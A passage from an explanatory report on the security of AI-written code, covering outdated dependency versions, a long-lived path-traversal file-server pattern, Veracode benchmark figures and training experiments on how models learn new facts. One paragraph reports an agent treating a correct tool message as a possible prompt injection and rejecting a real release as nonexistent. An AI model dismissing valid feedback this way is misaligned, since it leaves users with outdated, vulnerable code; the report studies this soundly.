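| Kimi-K2.5 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 20.8 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.4 | 40.4 | 12.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6 | 36.4 | 15.6 | 16.6 |
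| Qwen3-30B | 32.9 | 32.2 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 45.4 | 45.1 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 38.6 | 38.4 | 21.1 | 20.5 |

The instruction barely helped. GPT-5.4 improved the most, by about two percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight points worse. To follow the instruction, a model must rely on its training to identify versions with known CVEs, because the instruction doesn't list them.

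However, the same instruction raised the share of Claude's programs that passed BigCodeBench, a separate set of programming tasks with automatic tests, from 7% to 24%, so Claude must have been choosing versions differently. It may have left out more version numbers, in which case the latest-release rule would have filled in releases like `django==6.0.1` and counted them as vulnerable. The instruction may therefore work somewhat better than the table suggests, at least for Claude. Other tests of instructions use more specific wording.

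The list of safe versions worked far better. The vulnerable share fell by 11 percentage points for Qwen3-30B and by 31 for GPT-5.4. The share of GPT-5.4's tasks with any known CVE dropped from 46.2% to 10.9%. The programs generally worked better too. On BigCodeBench, Claude's pass rate rose from 7% to 46%, although GPT-5.4's slipped from 49% to 47%. Adding documentation made little further difference.

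Some vulnerable versions remained even with the list. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models added libraries that the list didn't cover. The outdated list of releases may be another cause. If it ended at Django 6.0.1, the researchers probably had no clean version of Django to offer. Django appears in 88 of the 1,000 tasks.

The experiment shows that models can use correct version information when they receive it. However, the researchers already knew which libraries each task involved. A real tool would have to work that out from the request or from a first draft before it could look anything up.

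### Known-vulnerable versions in pull requests

Figures from real projects are much lower. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents and 6,618 by people, from 2,807 popular GitHub projects. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. The researchers found 117,062 changes to dependencies across seven package ecosystems, the separate systems through which languages such as Python and JavaScript distribute libraries.

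For each library that a pull request added or updated, the researchers checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public when the request was submitted.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, a fixed version was available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Of these, the fix required a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
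| Vulnerabilities fixed, across all changes | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents chose known-vulnerable versions one and a half times as often as people did. Their choices were also harder to repair because they more often needed a major upgrade, which changes the first part of the version number (for example, from 1.x to 2.x) and often requires changes to the code. This difference suggests that agents picked releases from older series, much as the models did in PinTrace. However, critical flaws made up 23% of the vulnerabilities that people introduced, compared with 12% of those that agents introduced.

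The comparison between agents and people is weak. Singla and colleagues didn't know whether the two groups were doing similar work, and they present the human figures only as context. The totals suggest the work differed, since people made almost ten dependency changes per pull request and agents made fewer than two. Large maintenance updates, which are often made to replace old versions, could account for much of the human total and the many vulnerabilities people fixed.

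### Why 2% and 50% can both be right

PinTrace counts a task as exposed if any library in it has a known CVE, while the pull-request study counts individual dependencies. This difference explains only a little of the gap, because GPT-5.4's vulnerable share in PinTrace is still 40.5% when counted by individual reference.

The choice of libraries matters more. Every library in the PinTrace sample has at least one known vulnerability, but real projects also depend on many packages that have none, and any version of those counts as safe. The two kinds of figure are related as follows:

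```
vulnerable share of all dependencies
    = share of dependencies with any recorded vulnerability
      × vulnerable share among those
```

If 40% of the dependencies with a vulnerability record were vulnerable, an overall share of 2.46% would mean that only about 6% of all dependencies had such a record. The real proportion is probably higher, since popular packages attract more security research. The mix of libraries could therefore explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

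The studies also use different cutoff dates for known flaws. Singla and colleagues counted only flaws that were public when the author submitted the pull request, while Wang and colleagues counted all flaws public by February 2026. A pull request from 2 February that installed Django 6.0.1 would count as vulnerable only under Wang and colleagues' standard.

Package managers are another reason, and a more recent experiment shows their effect. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 tasks to two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each task was a request for a feature and didn't mention any library. They ran every task three times and checked whether the agent's choice allowed the newest release as of 2 October 2026. The table shows how often the choice excluded that release.

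| Where the package comes from | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| Go modules | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The agents did well where a command could find the version for them. In Python projects they usually ran `uv add`, which looks up the newest release and writes it into the dependency file. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a project, has no such command, so the agent has to write the number itself:

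```
uv add numpy                  # the tool looks up the version
uses: actions/checkout@v4     # the model supplies the version
```

At the time, the newest release of `actions/checkout` was 7.0.1. The same model scored 0% in one ecosystem and 100% in another, so its training cutoff alone can't explain the difference. The Maven results show that looking up a version can help. Opus checked the online index before writing the file in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek in only 14.

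An outdated version doesn't necessarily have a known CVE, and Sharma and colleagues measured only whether versions were current. Some of the old choices were also deliberate, such as when both agents used an old Kotlin release for a project that had to run on Java 7. The Python result still helps explain the gap. PinTrace required models to write version numbers from memory, while an agent working in a project can leave the choice to the package manager.

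An agent can also install the packages and run the project's tests before it submits a pull request, which exposes many of the broken combinations in PinTrace. The user may correct a version too, and maintainers can reject a bad choice when they review the request, so the share of vulnerable versions that reaches the finished software could be lower than 2.46%.

The PinTrace figures are therefore more relevant to someone who copies a version number out of a chat, and the pull-request figures are more relevant to a team whose agents work inside a project. Even the 2.46% rate amounts to 924 known-vulnerable choices in this sample, and a fixed version was already available for most of them.

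Sharma and colleagues also built YUL, a tool that checks each dependency before the agent can write it to a file, blocks outdated ones and returns the newest release. With YUL installed, Opus ended up using the newest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it first tried an old one, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. But the newest release is not always the best choice. On 20 May 2024, such a tool would have recommended Requests 2.32.0, which the maintainers soon withdrew.

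In 11 runs, DeepSeek treated YUL's message as a possible prompt injection because the recommended releases were newer than anything in its training data. In one run it rejected version 7 of a GitHub action as nonexistent. Opus accepted the same kind of message. Claude Code's system prompt tells the model to treat feedback from tools like YUL as coming from the user, while OpenCode passed the message on as an unexplained error. How a coding tool presents correct information can therefore affect whether the model changes its code.

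## Insecure patterns that persist long after disclosure

A model that has learned an insecure coding pattern can put it into a program whose libraries are all up to date. A package manager can look up the newest release of a library, but there is no equivalent lookup for insecure patterns. Some of these patterns are older than any coding model, and warnings about them were public long before the models' cutoffs, so a lack of recent data can't explain why models still produce them.

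### A file server from 2010

Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced one such pattern over fifteen years. It is a small web server for Node.js, the system that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and its job is to send visitors the files in one folder. In outline:

```js
const wanted = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
const file = path.join(process.cwd(), wanted);
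response.end(fs.readFileSync(file));
```

The first line takes the path from the visitor's request, the second adds it to the server's folder, and the third sends the file. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", and `path.join` follows them. If the server runs in `/home/myapp` and a visitor requests `/../../etc/passwd`, the result is `/etc/passwd`, the machine's list of user accounts. This weakness, called path traversal (CWE-22), lets the visitor read any file that the server program can read.

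One extra line before the second blocks the attack:

```js
if (wanted.includes("..")) return response.end();
```

The oldest copy that Akhoundali and colleagues found is in a 2010 gist, a snippet shared on GitHub. A developer commented in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. Another repeated the warning in 2014, but someone else tested the code and declared it safe. The same argument recurred in 2018. By then the pattern had spread to Stack Overflow and to Mozilla's documentation for web developers. One Stack Overflow page with the code has had more than 758,000 views, and Mozilla's documentation contained it from 2015 until a correction in 2022. Several programming courses also taught it.

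The developers who called the code safe had tested it in a reasonable way, but with a tool that concealed the flaw. Web browsers and curl, a common command-line program for making web requests, change `/../../etc/passwd` to `/etc/passwd` before sending it. The server then looks for that path inside its own folder and doesn't find it. To see the flaw, a tester has to run curl with the option `--path-as-is`, which leaves the dots in place. An attacker can write a program that does the same.

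Training data that included the gist and its comments would have contained both correct warnings and confident statements that the code was fine, along with many more copies of the code with no comment at all.

Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for files containing the pattern's typical keywords and ran a scanner over the 41,870 results. They then started each flagged program in an isolated environment and attacked it. The attack succeeded against 1,756 projects, with a median severity of 9.1 out of 10. The true number of vulnerable projects is higher, because many programs wouldn't start automatically. The researchers started 30 of the most popular ones by hand, and nine were vulnerable.

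The researchers sent full details and a patch to 464 projects, but only 63 fixed the flaw. Most of the vulnerable code therefore stayed on GitHub, where model developers could still collect it as training data.

### The same server from chatbots

Akhoundali and colleagues also asked popular chatbots to write a file server without third-party libraries. They ran each request ten times per chatbot and attacked the resulting programs.

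| Request | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| A file server, with no mention of security | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| A follow-up in the same conversation, asking the chatbot to secure its code | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |
| A secure file server, in a new conversation | 56 of 80 (70%) |

The first two rows come from the same conversations, so the chatbots repaired at least 34 servers that they had just written. In those cases the model could write the defence but hadn't done so unprompted. GPT-3.5 and one of Copilot's modes never wrote a secure server, whatever the request.

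Asking for secure code at the start worked less well than asking for it afterwards. One possible reason is that a follow-up request gives the model a finished program to inspect, while with an opening request it has to anticipate the flaw. Neither request mentioned path traversal.

Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the many public copies contaminated the models, which is plausible, but they did not examine any training data. The three lines are the shortest way to write such a server, so a model could produce them without having memorised a copy. The ban on third-party libraries probably also raised the failure rate, since it ruled out ready-made file servers that include the check.

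GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the other chatbots are old by now too. Later studies of path traversal used different tasks, so their figures aren't comparable with the 76 of 80, but the weakness hasn't gone away. In *A.S.E* (2025), which tests models on writing code inside existing projects, path traversal was the hardest of four weaknesses, and even the best model scored below 50 out of 100. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (July 2026) reported path traversal in scripts from all three AI platforms it compared.

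*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) attributes 79% of the path traversal flaws in the newer code to insufficient cleaning of outside input. Some programs had no check. In others, the model had learned to check file names from untrusted sources, but tested only that the name contained an expected extension such as `.jpg`, which an attacker can satisfy by putting those characters elsewhere in the name.

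The best recent evidence on whether generated programs survive an attack comes from *BaxBench* (2025). Each of its 28 tasks describes the server side of a web application, which a model can build with any of 14 programming frameworks. The researchers run ordinary tests on the finished program, then attack it to look for several kinds of weakness. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three new runs from October 2026. Without security guidance, 17 of 26 working programs withstood the attacks in the first run, 16 of 23 in the second and 18 of 24 in the third, or 70% overall. The programs that passed may have flaws that these attacks don't reach.

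### Deprecated functions in code completion

A programmer's own files can also lead a model to produce outdated code. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied this in code completion, where the model sees the beginning of a function and suggests the rest.

One example comes from PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. In August 2019 its maintainers deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq`, and in June 2021 they deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A model that had learned only the first replacement would now recommend a deprecated function.

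The researchers collected 145 deprecated functions from eight Python libraries and paired each with its replacement. They then searched public projects and found 9,022 functions that called a deprecated one and 19,103 that called a replacement. They cut each function off just before the call and had seven models write the next line. The open models were small, with 350 million to 7 billion weights, and the only commercial one was GPT-3.5.

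All seven models wrote deprecated calls, and they were much more likely to do so after lines from an outdated function than after lines from an up-to-date one. Code from 2018 has the imports, variable names and neighbouring calls of its time, and a model trained to predict the next piece of text will tend to continue in the same style. A team with an old codebase may therefore keep getting deprecated calls even after it switches to a newer model.

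Coding models have plenty of old code to imitate. Wang, Huang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that programmers eventually upgrade only 22% of outdated calls.

In one attempted repair, a program replaced the name of each deprecated function a model called with the new name, then let the model write the rest of the line. This fixed more than 85% of the deprecated calls for every open model, so the models could evidently use the new functions once the name was in place. The program needed a list of deprecated functions. A written hint to use the new function was less effective.

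The study is now old, more than half of its outdated examples come from PyTorch, and most deprecations have nothing to do with security. However, the tendency to use old material has persisted in newer models. In October 2026, two current coding agents still wrote outdated version numbers for GitHub Actions in every run.

### Veracode's repeated tests

Veracode, a company that sells security scanners, has run the same kind of test on new models since 2025. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the design. There are 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. In each, the model completes a function from a comment that describes what it should do, and it can do so safely or unsafely. The request doesn't mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the answer for one of four weaknesses, with 20 tasks for each:

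- SQL injection, in which a visitor's input becomes part of a database command
- weak cryptography, such as an encryption method that attackers can break
- cross-site scripting, the flaw that output encoding prevents
- log injection, in which a visitor's input adds false entries to a program's log

All four weaknesses were well known before any of the models existed. The average pass rate was about 55% in 2025 and again in spring 2026. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published that summer, gives an average of 56%. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, and six of the eleven new models scored between 50 and 53%. On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced its "first meaningful gain", an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

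The 68% that the announcement gives as the previous high was only the best result of the summer. A year earlier, Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. The best score has therefore risen by one point in a year, while the average has risen by about seven points.

The results for each weakness are harder to reconcile with the headline. The 2025 figures below come from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, and the July and October 2026 figures come from Vonk (2026), *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. The second-to-last row is the unweighted average of the four rates above it.

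| Pass rate (%) | 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 85.6 | 86 | 87 | 87.4 |
| SQL injection | 80.4 | 82 | 83 | 83.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Log injection | 12 | 13 | 12 | 12.6 |
| Average of the four | 48 | 49 | 49 | 50 |
| Average that Veracode reports | 55 | 55 | 56 | 62 |

If each weakness has 20 tasks, the last two rows should match. Vonk noticed the mismatch in the October figures and could not explain it. It was there from the start, at six or seven points, and has grown to almost twelve. Nor can rounding account for it. Suppose that every model in October had a perfect score on cryptography and SQL injection. With x and y as the pass rates for the other two weaknesses, an average of 62% would require

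```
(100 + 100 + x + y) / 4 = 62,   so   x + y = 48
```

but the published rates for those two add up to only 30.6.

Either the tasks no longer count equally, or the detailed rates cover a different set of models from the headline. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) provides some support for the second explanation. It gives averages of 53% for large models and 51% for medium and small ones, and no mixture of those groups can average 56%. The detailed rates may include older models that the headline leaves out.

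Vonk concludes that nearly all of the October gain came from cross-site scripting, where the remedy is usually a single safe function. But if older models are lowering the detailed rates, the newest ones could have improved on all four weaknesses without much effect on the table. By the same arithmetic, a model with 73% overall must have passed at least 46% of the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks, if all tasks count equally. The headline figure also compares 18 models in October with a different 11 in July, so part of the rise may come from the choice of models.

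Veracode attributes the low scores to old training code and cites Java as evidence. Models passed only 29% of the Java tasks in spring 2026, compared with 57 to 62% for the other languages, and public projects contain a great deal of Java that predates modern security practice. But the amount of insecure code in the training data can't fully explain the scores. Veracode notes that old projects are also full of unsafe database commands, yet models avoid SQL injection flaws more than 80% of the time.

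Veracode's other explanation fits the difference between weaknesses better. A programmer can prevent SQL injection in the line that contains the database command. Log injection depends on where a value came from and what has happened to it since:

```python
log.info("Failed login: " + name)
```

If `name` can contain a line break, an attacker can use it to write a second, false entry. The line of code is harmless if another part of the program has already removed line breaks, so a model has to trace the value through the program to distinguish the two cases.

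A scanner has the same difficulty when it sees only one function. It may flag a value that the rest of the program would have cleaned, which could partly explain the very low scores for log injection. In the file-server study, Akhoundali and colleagues were able to run 4,489 of the files that their scanner, a different product, had flagged. Their attacks worked on 1,756 of them, or 39%. Some of the rest may have been vulnerable to other attacks, but a scanner's pass rate is still based on warnings rather than working attacks.

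Veracode also has a commercial interest in the result. According to Vonk, the October report concludes that a mid-range model combined with Veracode's scanner is safer than the best model without one.

### Models that name the defence and leave it out

A July 2026 study used more realistic tasks. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report gave 200 tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash (reported in Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*). Some tasks asked for short pieces of code. Others had the model work on an open-source project at a point where the original programmers had introduced a vulnerability.

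The models produced working code in 83 to 95% of tasks, up from 44 to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24 to 36% of answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. Many of those flaws were public before the models were trained.

Checkmarx, which sells application security products, paid for the study. The company says it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions, but the results suit its business. The tasks also push the failure rate up because each contains a known security trap, while much ordinary programming involves no security decision. The figures therefore don't mean that two thirds of all generated code is vulnerable.

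Kabanov's most useful evidence on why the models failed is that they could often name the right defence when asked directly. In several cases, a model wrote the exact defence into its planning notes and then produced code without it. Patir and colleagues found the same gap between stating and using a fact when they studied cross-site scripting in much smaller models.

Kabanov also tried to close the gap. The table gives the results that Lagonsin reports.

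| Change to the process | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to follow security best practice | 1 to 8 percentage points better on the project tasks |
| Ask it to reason harder | No gain in security, and half as many working solutions |
| Have it list possible attacks before it writes code | 43 to 49% working and secure |
| Add a security review afterwards | 47 to 56% working and secure |

None of these steps gives the model new facts about vulnerabilities. If listing possible attacks raises the share of secure code to almost half, the model already had the relevant knowledge in many of the tasks it had failed. The last two steps use four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

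*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports related evidence from smaller models. A model with 14 billion weights was given a description and examples of a weakness, then asked whether a piece of code had the same flaw. It was right 40% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the numbers that the model computes internally while reading code was right 75% of the time. So the model's internal state contained information about the flaw that didn't reach its answer, though some of the classifier's accuracy may come from the labelled examples it was trained on. Results like these have encouraged attempts to correct the weights directly.

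### Pull requests by agents and by people

All of these tests measure models against perfect code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared coding agents with people, and the agents did slightly better.

The study starts from the same 33,596 agent pull requests that Singla and colleagues used to study dependencies. Kraishan added 4,027 pull requests that people made during the same months, December 2024 to July 2025, in projects that also received work from agents. A program searched the new Python, JavaScript and TypeScript lines for patterns typical of eight weaknesses. It could search 7,708 pull requests by agents and 1,225 by people.

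| Share of pull requests with a suspicious pattern | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight weaknesses | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Passwords or keys written into the code | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Text run directly as code | 0.2% | 0.8% |

No weakness was significantly more common in the agents' code than in people's, though results varied by product. Claude Code had a suspicious pattern in 9.5% of its pull requests, about twice the human rate, but its pull requests were also by far the largest, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people.

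This is evidence against the idea that agents fill projects with flaws that people would have avoided. It is also consistent with the history of the file server, which people copied for a decade before chatbots did. A 62% pass rate on Veracode's tasks can't show whether models are worse than programmers without programmers' answers to the same tasks.

But the search could easily have missed the weaknesses that models handle worst. Log injection wasn't among the eight. For path traversal, the program looked for paths built inside the command that opens a file. The old file server builds its path one line earlier, so the search would probably have missed it. An earlier version of this detector wrongly matched ordinary import lines, which inflated the count about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it.

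A rate of 4.6% among 1,225 pull requests is only about 56 cases, spread over eight weaknesses. Cross-site scripting and weak cryptography appeared somewhat more often in the agents' code, but in too few cases to rule out chance. The agents may also have received easier work, and their users may have corrected the code before submitting it.

### Old weaknesses and new ones

The chance that a model writes safe code when nobody mentions security can be split into parts:

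```
P(safe) = P(known) × P(used | known) + P(safe by luck)
```

Here "known" means that the model's weights contain the relevant fact, and "safe by luck" means that the code is safe for some other reason. For a weakness such as SQL injection, P(known) should be close to 1 in any large model, because textbooks have described it for decades. A test of an old weakness therefore mostly measures P(used | known), the probability that a model uses a relevant fact its weights contain. For a flaw disclosed last week, P(known) is 0 until a model with newer training data comes out.

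We can learn almost nothing from the tests in this section about how fast P(known) rises. A model that learned of cross-site scripting the day after its discovery could score the same on Veracode's tasks as one that learned of it twenty years later. Improvement from one round to the next doesn't measure speed either, because the information was available to every model in the series, and the whole gain could come from better use of old knowledge.

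The tests give a reason to expect insecure code even after news of a weakness reaches a model. If a model often fails to apply a defence it can name, adding an advisory to its training data may raise P(known) to 1 and still leave much of its code unsafe. How much stays unsafe probably depends on the weakness. A safe replacement for `yaml.load` fits in one line, like the defence against SQL injection. Prompt injection is more like log injection, because the programmer has to trace untrusted text through the program and decide what it may influence.

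Asking models with cutoffs before and after Mozilla's 2022 correction of the file server to write the same server would not show how quickly the correction reached them. The vulnerable code was still on Stack Overflow in 2025, and newer models differ from older ones in much more than their cutoff. If the newer models did better, nobody could tell whether the correction was the cause. To measure speed, a researcher would need to control the training data, add one new fact a known number of times, and test otherwise identical models with and without it.

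## Training experiments: how often a new fact must appear

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, with invented facts instead of security news. They used OLMo, a family of language models whose developer publishes the training data and many intermediate versions of the weights, so anyone with the hardware can resume training from one of those versions and add new text.

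The experiments covered pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. At each training step, the model processes about four million tokens, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. A rare fact may appear in one step and then not again for thousands of steps, while every step in between adjusts the same weights for other text.

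### Small gains that fade

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They added 40 of them to a model's training data ten times each in identical wording, once every 100 steps, and another 40 ten times each in varied wording. The remaining 40 appeared only once. Training then continued on ordinary text for 1,500 steps. Throughout, they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct ending of sentences about the passages. Some sentences came straight from a passage, some reworded it, and some combined several of its facts.

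The probability jumped with each appearance and then declined as training moved on to other text. A model with 7 billion weights gained more per appearance than one with 1 billion. After 1.5 trillion tokens of training, the model gained no more per appearance than it had after 170 billion.

The forgetting followed a regular curve. Let R(t) be the share of the gain that is left t tokens after its peak. Then

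```
R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)
```

where a is the rate of forgetting. For the larger model, 500 billion tokens into its training, a was 0.25 when passages appeared in identical wording and the test sentences reworded them. Each tenfold increase in t therefore cost a quarter of the original gain. Chang and colleagues call this a power law. They measure the gain on a logarithmic scale, so the probability itself falls as a power of t.

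If the line continues, nothing is left after about 95 billion tokens. This extrapolates far beyond the data, which cover only about 6 billion tokens of training after the last appearance.

### Why a fact seen too seldom never builds up

Call the point where nothing is left τ. Since R(τ) = 0, the formula gives R(t) = a × log₁₀(τ / t) up to that point. Suppose that a fact appears every T tokens, that each appearance adds the same gain G, and that each gain fades independently of the others. Just before the next appearance, the model retains

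```
S = G × a × Σ log₁₀(τ / kT)     for k = 1, 2, 3, ... while kT < τ
```

If T is longer than τ, the sum has no terms and S is zero. Each gain disappears before the next one arrives, so longer training at the same frequency doesn't help. With a = 0.25 and τ = 95 billion tokens, the formula gives:

| Tokens between appearances | Gain left just before the next one |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0 |
| 20 billion | 0.3 G |
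| 2 billion | 4.9 G |
| 200 million | 51 G |

Treating the fading as independent is a simplification, and the growth must stop at some point because a probability can't exceed 1. But Chang and colleagues found that the gain was largest at the first appearance and roughly constant after that.

In a training run of 10 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 105 evenly spaced appearances. A security advisory with a few hundred copies on the web would only just exceed it.

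Varied wording slowed forgetting in seven of nine comparisons. Identical copies produced a larger immediate gain, but the two methods ended at a similar level. Varied wording also nearly closed the gap between sentences copied from a passage and reworded ones. This matters for security news because programmers' requests rarely use an advisory's wording.

When the researchers cut the amount of text per step by a factor of 16, τ fell from 95 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Much of that drop occurred because each step covered less text. Measured in steps, τ fell by only about half.

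Chang and colleagues measured the probability of correct answers rather than what the model wrote, and a correct answer can become far more probable while remaining less probable than a wrong one. Nothing in OLMo's training data contradicted their invented passages about Mars, whereas every program that still calls an unsafe function contradicts a warning against using it.

### Frequency and recall

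Four studies relate how often a fact appears in training data to how well a model recalls it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested an OLMo model on 1,197 real facts in 12 languages. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, and Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained their own models on Wikipedia so they could count how often each fact appeared. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, controlled the frequency by mixing invented biographies into web text.

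| Study | Model size (weights) | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 7 billion | About 1.7 trillion tokens, mostly English | Correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of recall |
| Christoph and colleagues | 172 to 432 million | About 5 billion tokens | 26 to 33% correct for facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions, 79 to 89% for the rest |
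| Gottesman and colleagues | 170 million to 1 billion | 3.6 billion tokens, used up to six times | 7% of all questions correct, 66% of those about frequent pairs of names |
| Gu and colleagues | 14 million to 6.9 billion | 32 billion tokens in a typical run | Almost no biographies learned below a certain share of the data, rapid learning above it |

Liu and colleagues also looked for the number of documents that best separates the facts a model recalls from those it doesn't. For English, the best threshold was 108 documents, which classified 82% of facts correctly. However, the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate. 108 documents is therefore not a reliable minimum.

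The returns also diminish. Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve to their results in which x is the number of mentions:

```
P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α
```

The best of the eight models had an α of 0.12. At that value, halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many mentions of a fact.

These results are correlations, and frequent facts may be easier to learn for other reasons. Gu and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence of cause, and it shows that the number of appearances alone doesn't determine whether a model learns a fact. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, their model with 70 million weights learned almost none of them, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million weights also failed to learn them after each had appeared about 200 times.

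They attribute this to limited capacity. A small model's prediction errors fall most when its weights encode the patterns of ordinary web text, so it learns a fact only if that fact appears often enough relative to the rest of the training data. The required frequency fell with model size M roughly as 1/M^1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts that were about 14 times rarer.

The counts of 1,024 and 3,000 are therefore not reliable estimates for current commercial models. Christoph and colleagues' largest model had 432 million weights, Gottesman and colleagues' had 1 billion, and Gu and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on models with 70 and 410 million. Gu and colleagues warn that small models may be a poor guide to how larger ones respond to the same data. Mentioning a fact more often also helps models with 7 billion weights, but larger models probably need fewer mentions.

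### What upweighting changes

Developers can't control how many advisories are published, but they can train on the existing ones more often. For example, if a hypothetical training collection of 10 trillion tokens contained 200,000 uses of an old function and 500 texts warning against it, the developer could sample the warnings 10 or 100 times as often as other text.

| Weight on the warnings | Warnings seen in training | Old uses per warning | Tokens between warnings |
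|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 400 | 20 billion |
| 10 | 5,000 | 40 | 2 billion |
| 100 | 50,000 | 4 | 200 million |

The warnings would need a weight of 400 to match the old uses in number. Removing 90% of the old uses and giving the warnings a weight of 10 changes the ratio as much as a weight of 100 alone.

The last two columns measure different things. On Chang and colleagues' curve, a weight of 10 raises the retained gain from the equivalent of a third of one appearance to almost five appearances. That might be enough for the model to answer a question about the function correctly. But old uses would still outnumber warnings by 40 to 1, and a warning in prose gives the model little practice in writing the new call. Rephrasing some of the warnings as repaired programs should give it more of that practice.

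If each warning is 1,000 tokens long, a weight of 100 adds about 50 million tokens for one function, a trivial amount. Doing the same for 100,000 flaws would add 5 trillion tokens, half the size of the original collection.

Gu and colleagues trained a model with 410 million weights on data that was 30% biographies. The model lost about two percentage points on general tests and still learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies. Training on fewer biographies worked better. With a random 56% of them, the model learned about 40% of the full set, and its loss of general ability stayed within the limit the researchers had set. With 62.5%, each biography appeared too rarely for the model to learn it, and accuracy was almost zero.

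Shorter text also helped. The researchers condensed real Wikipedia biographies into lines with a name, a birth date and an occupation, and added these lines to the originals without raising the total share of biographies. When the short lines amounted to 30% of the length of the originals, the model learned 20 times as many facts. A developer could condense an advisory in the same way:

```
requests | before 2.32.0 | CVE-2024-35195 | use 2.32.2 or later
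```

Both results suggest that a developer with limited room in the training data should repeat short notices about the most widely used libraries rather than include every advisory once.

### Later placement

What a model learns from a text has less time to fade if the text appears near the end of training. By Chang and colleagues' formula, about half the gain from a text remains if training ends a billion tokens after the text appears, but only 7% remains if training ends 50 billion tokens after. Forgetting was also slower late in OLMo's training, when the training program made smaller adjustments to the weights.

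Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern in natural text. Their largest model learned the highest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps of training. It also kept forgetting facts, including some with more than a thousand mentions. The facts were about people, countries and films, so the result shows only that placing new facts late in training can help in principle. A model that saw security advisories late in training would already have learned from years of old code.

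### Removing old code

The most direct security experiments remove flawed code from the training data. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) further trained DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion weights, on 4.4 million Python functions. The scanner Semgrep had flagged about 5% of the functions for a flaw. The researchers then trained a second copy without the flagged functions or those with syntax errors. Each copy wrote the same 551,641 functions from their descriptions.

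Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first copy's functions and 2.16% of the second's. The second copy's code worked about as well as the first's. Removing one function in 17 from the training data cut the flagged output by almost two thirds, even though the model had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, most of them code, which the researchers left unchanged.

The gain in security is harder to judge. Most of Semgrep's rules concern security, but the totals also include maintenance and style problems. The researchers used Semgrep both to select functions for removal and to evaluate the results, so flaws it can't detect could remain as common as before. Removing the same functions from the start might do more, but the experiment took place after pretraining and didn't test this.

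Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, tried the same idea with a smaller model, removing the 6% of functions that another scanner had flagged. They tested only five requests, and most of the output was unusable. The model trained without those functions protected one database query that the other model left open to SQL injection, but a single query is almost no evidence that the removal helped. Even that version repeated the same condition many times and needed repair.

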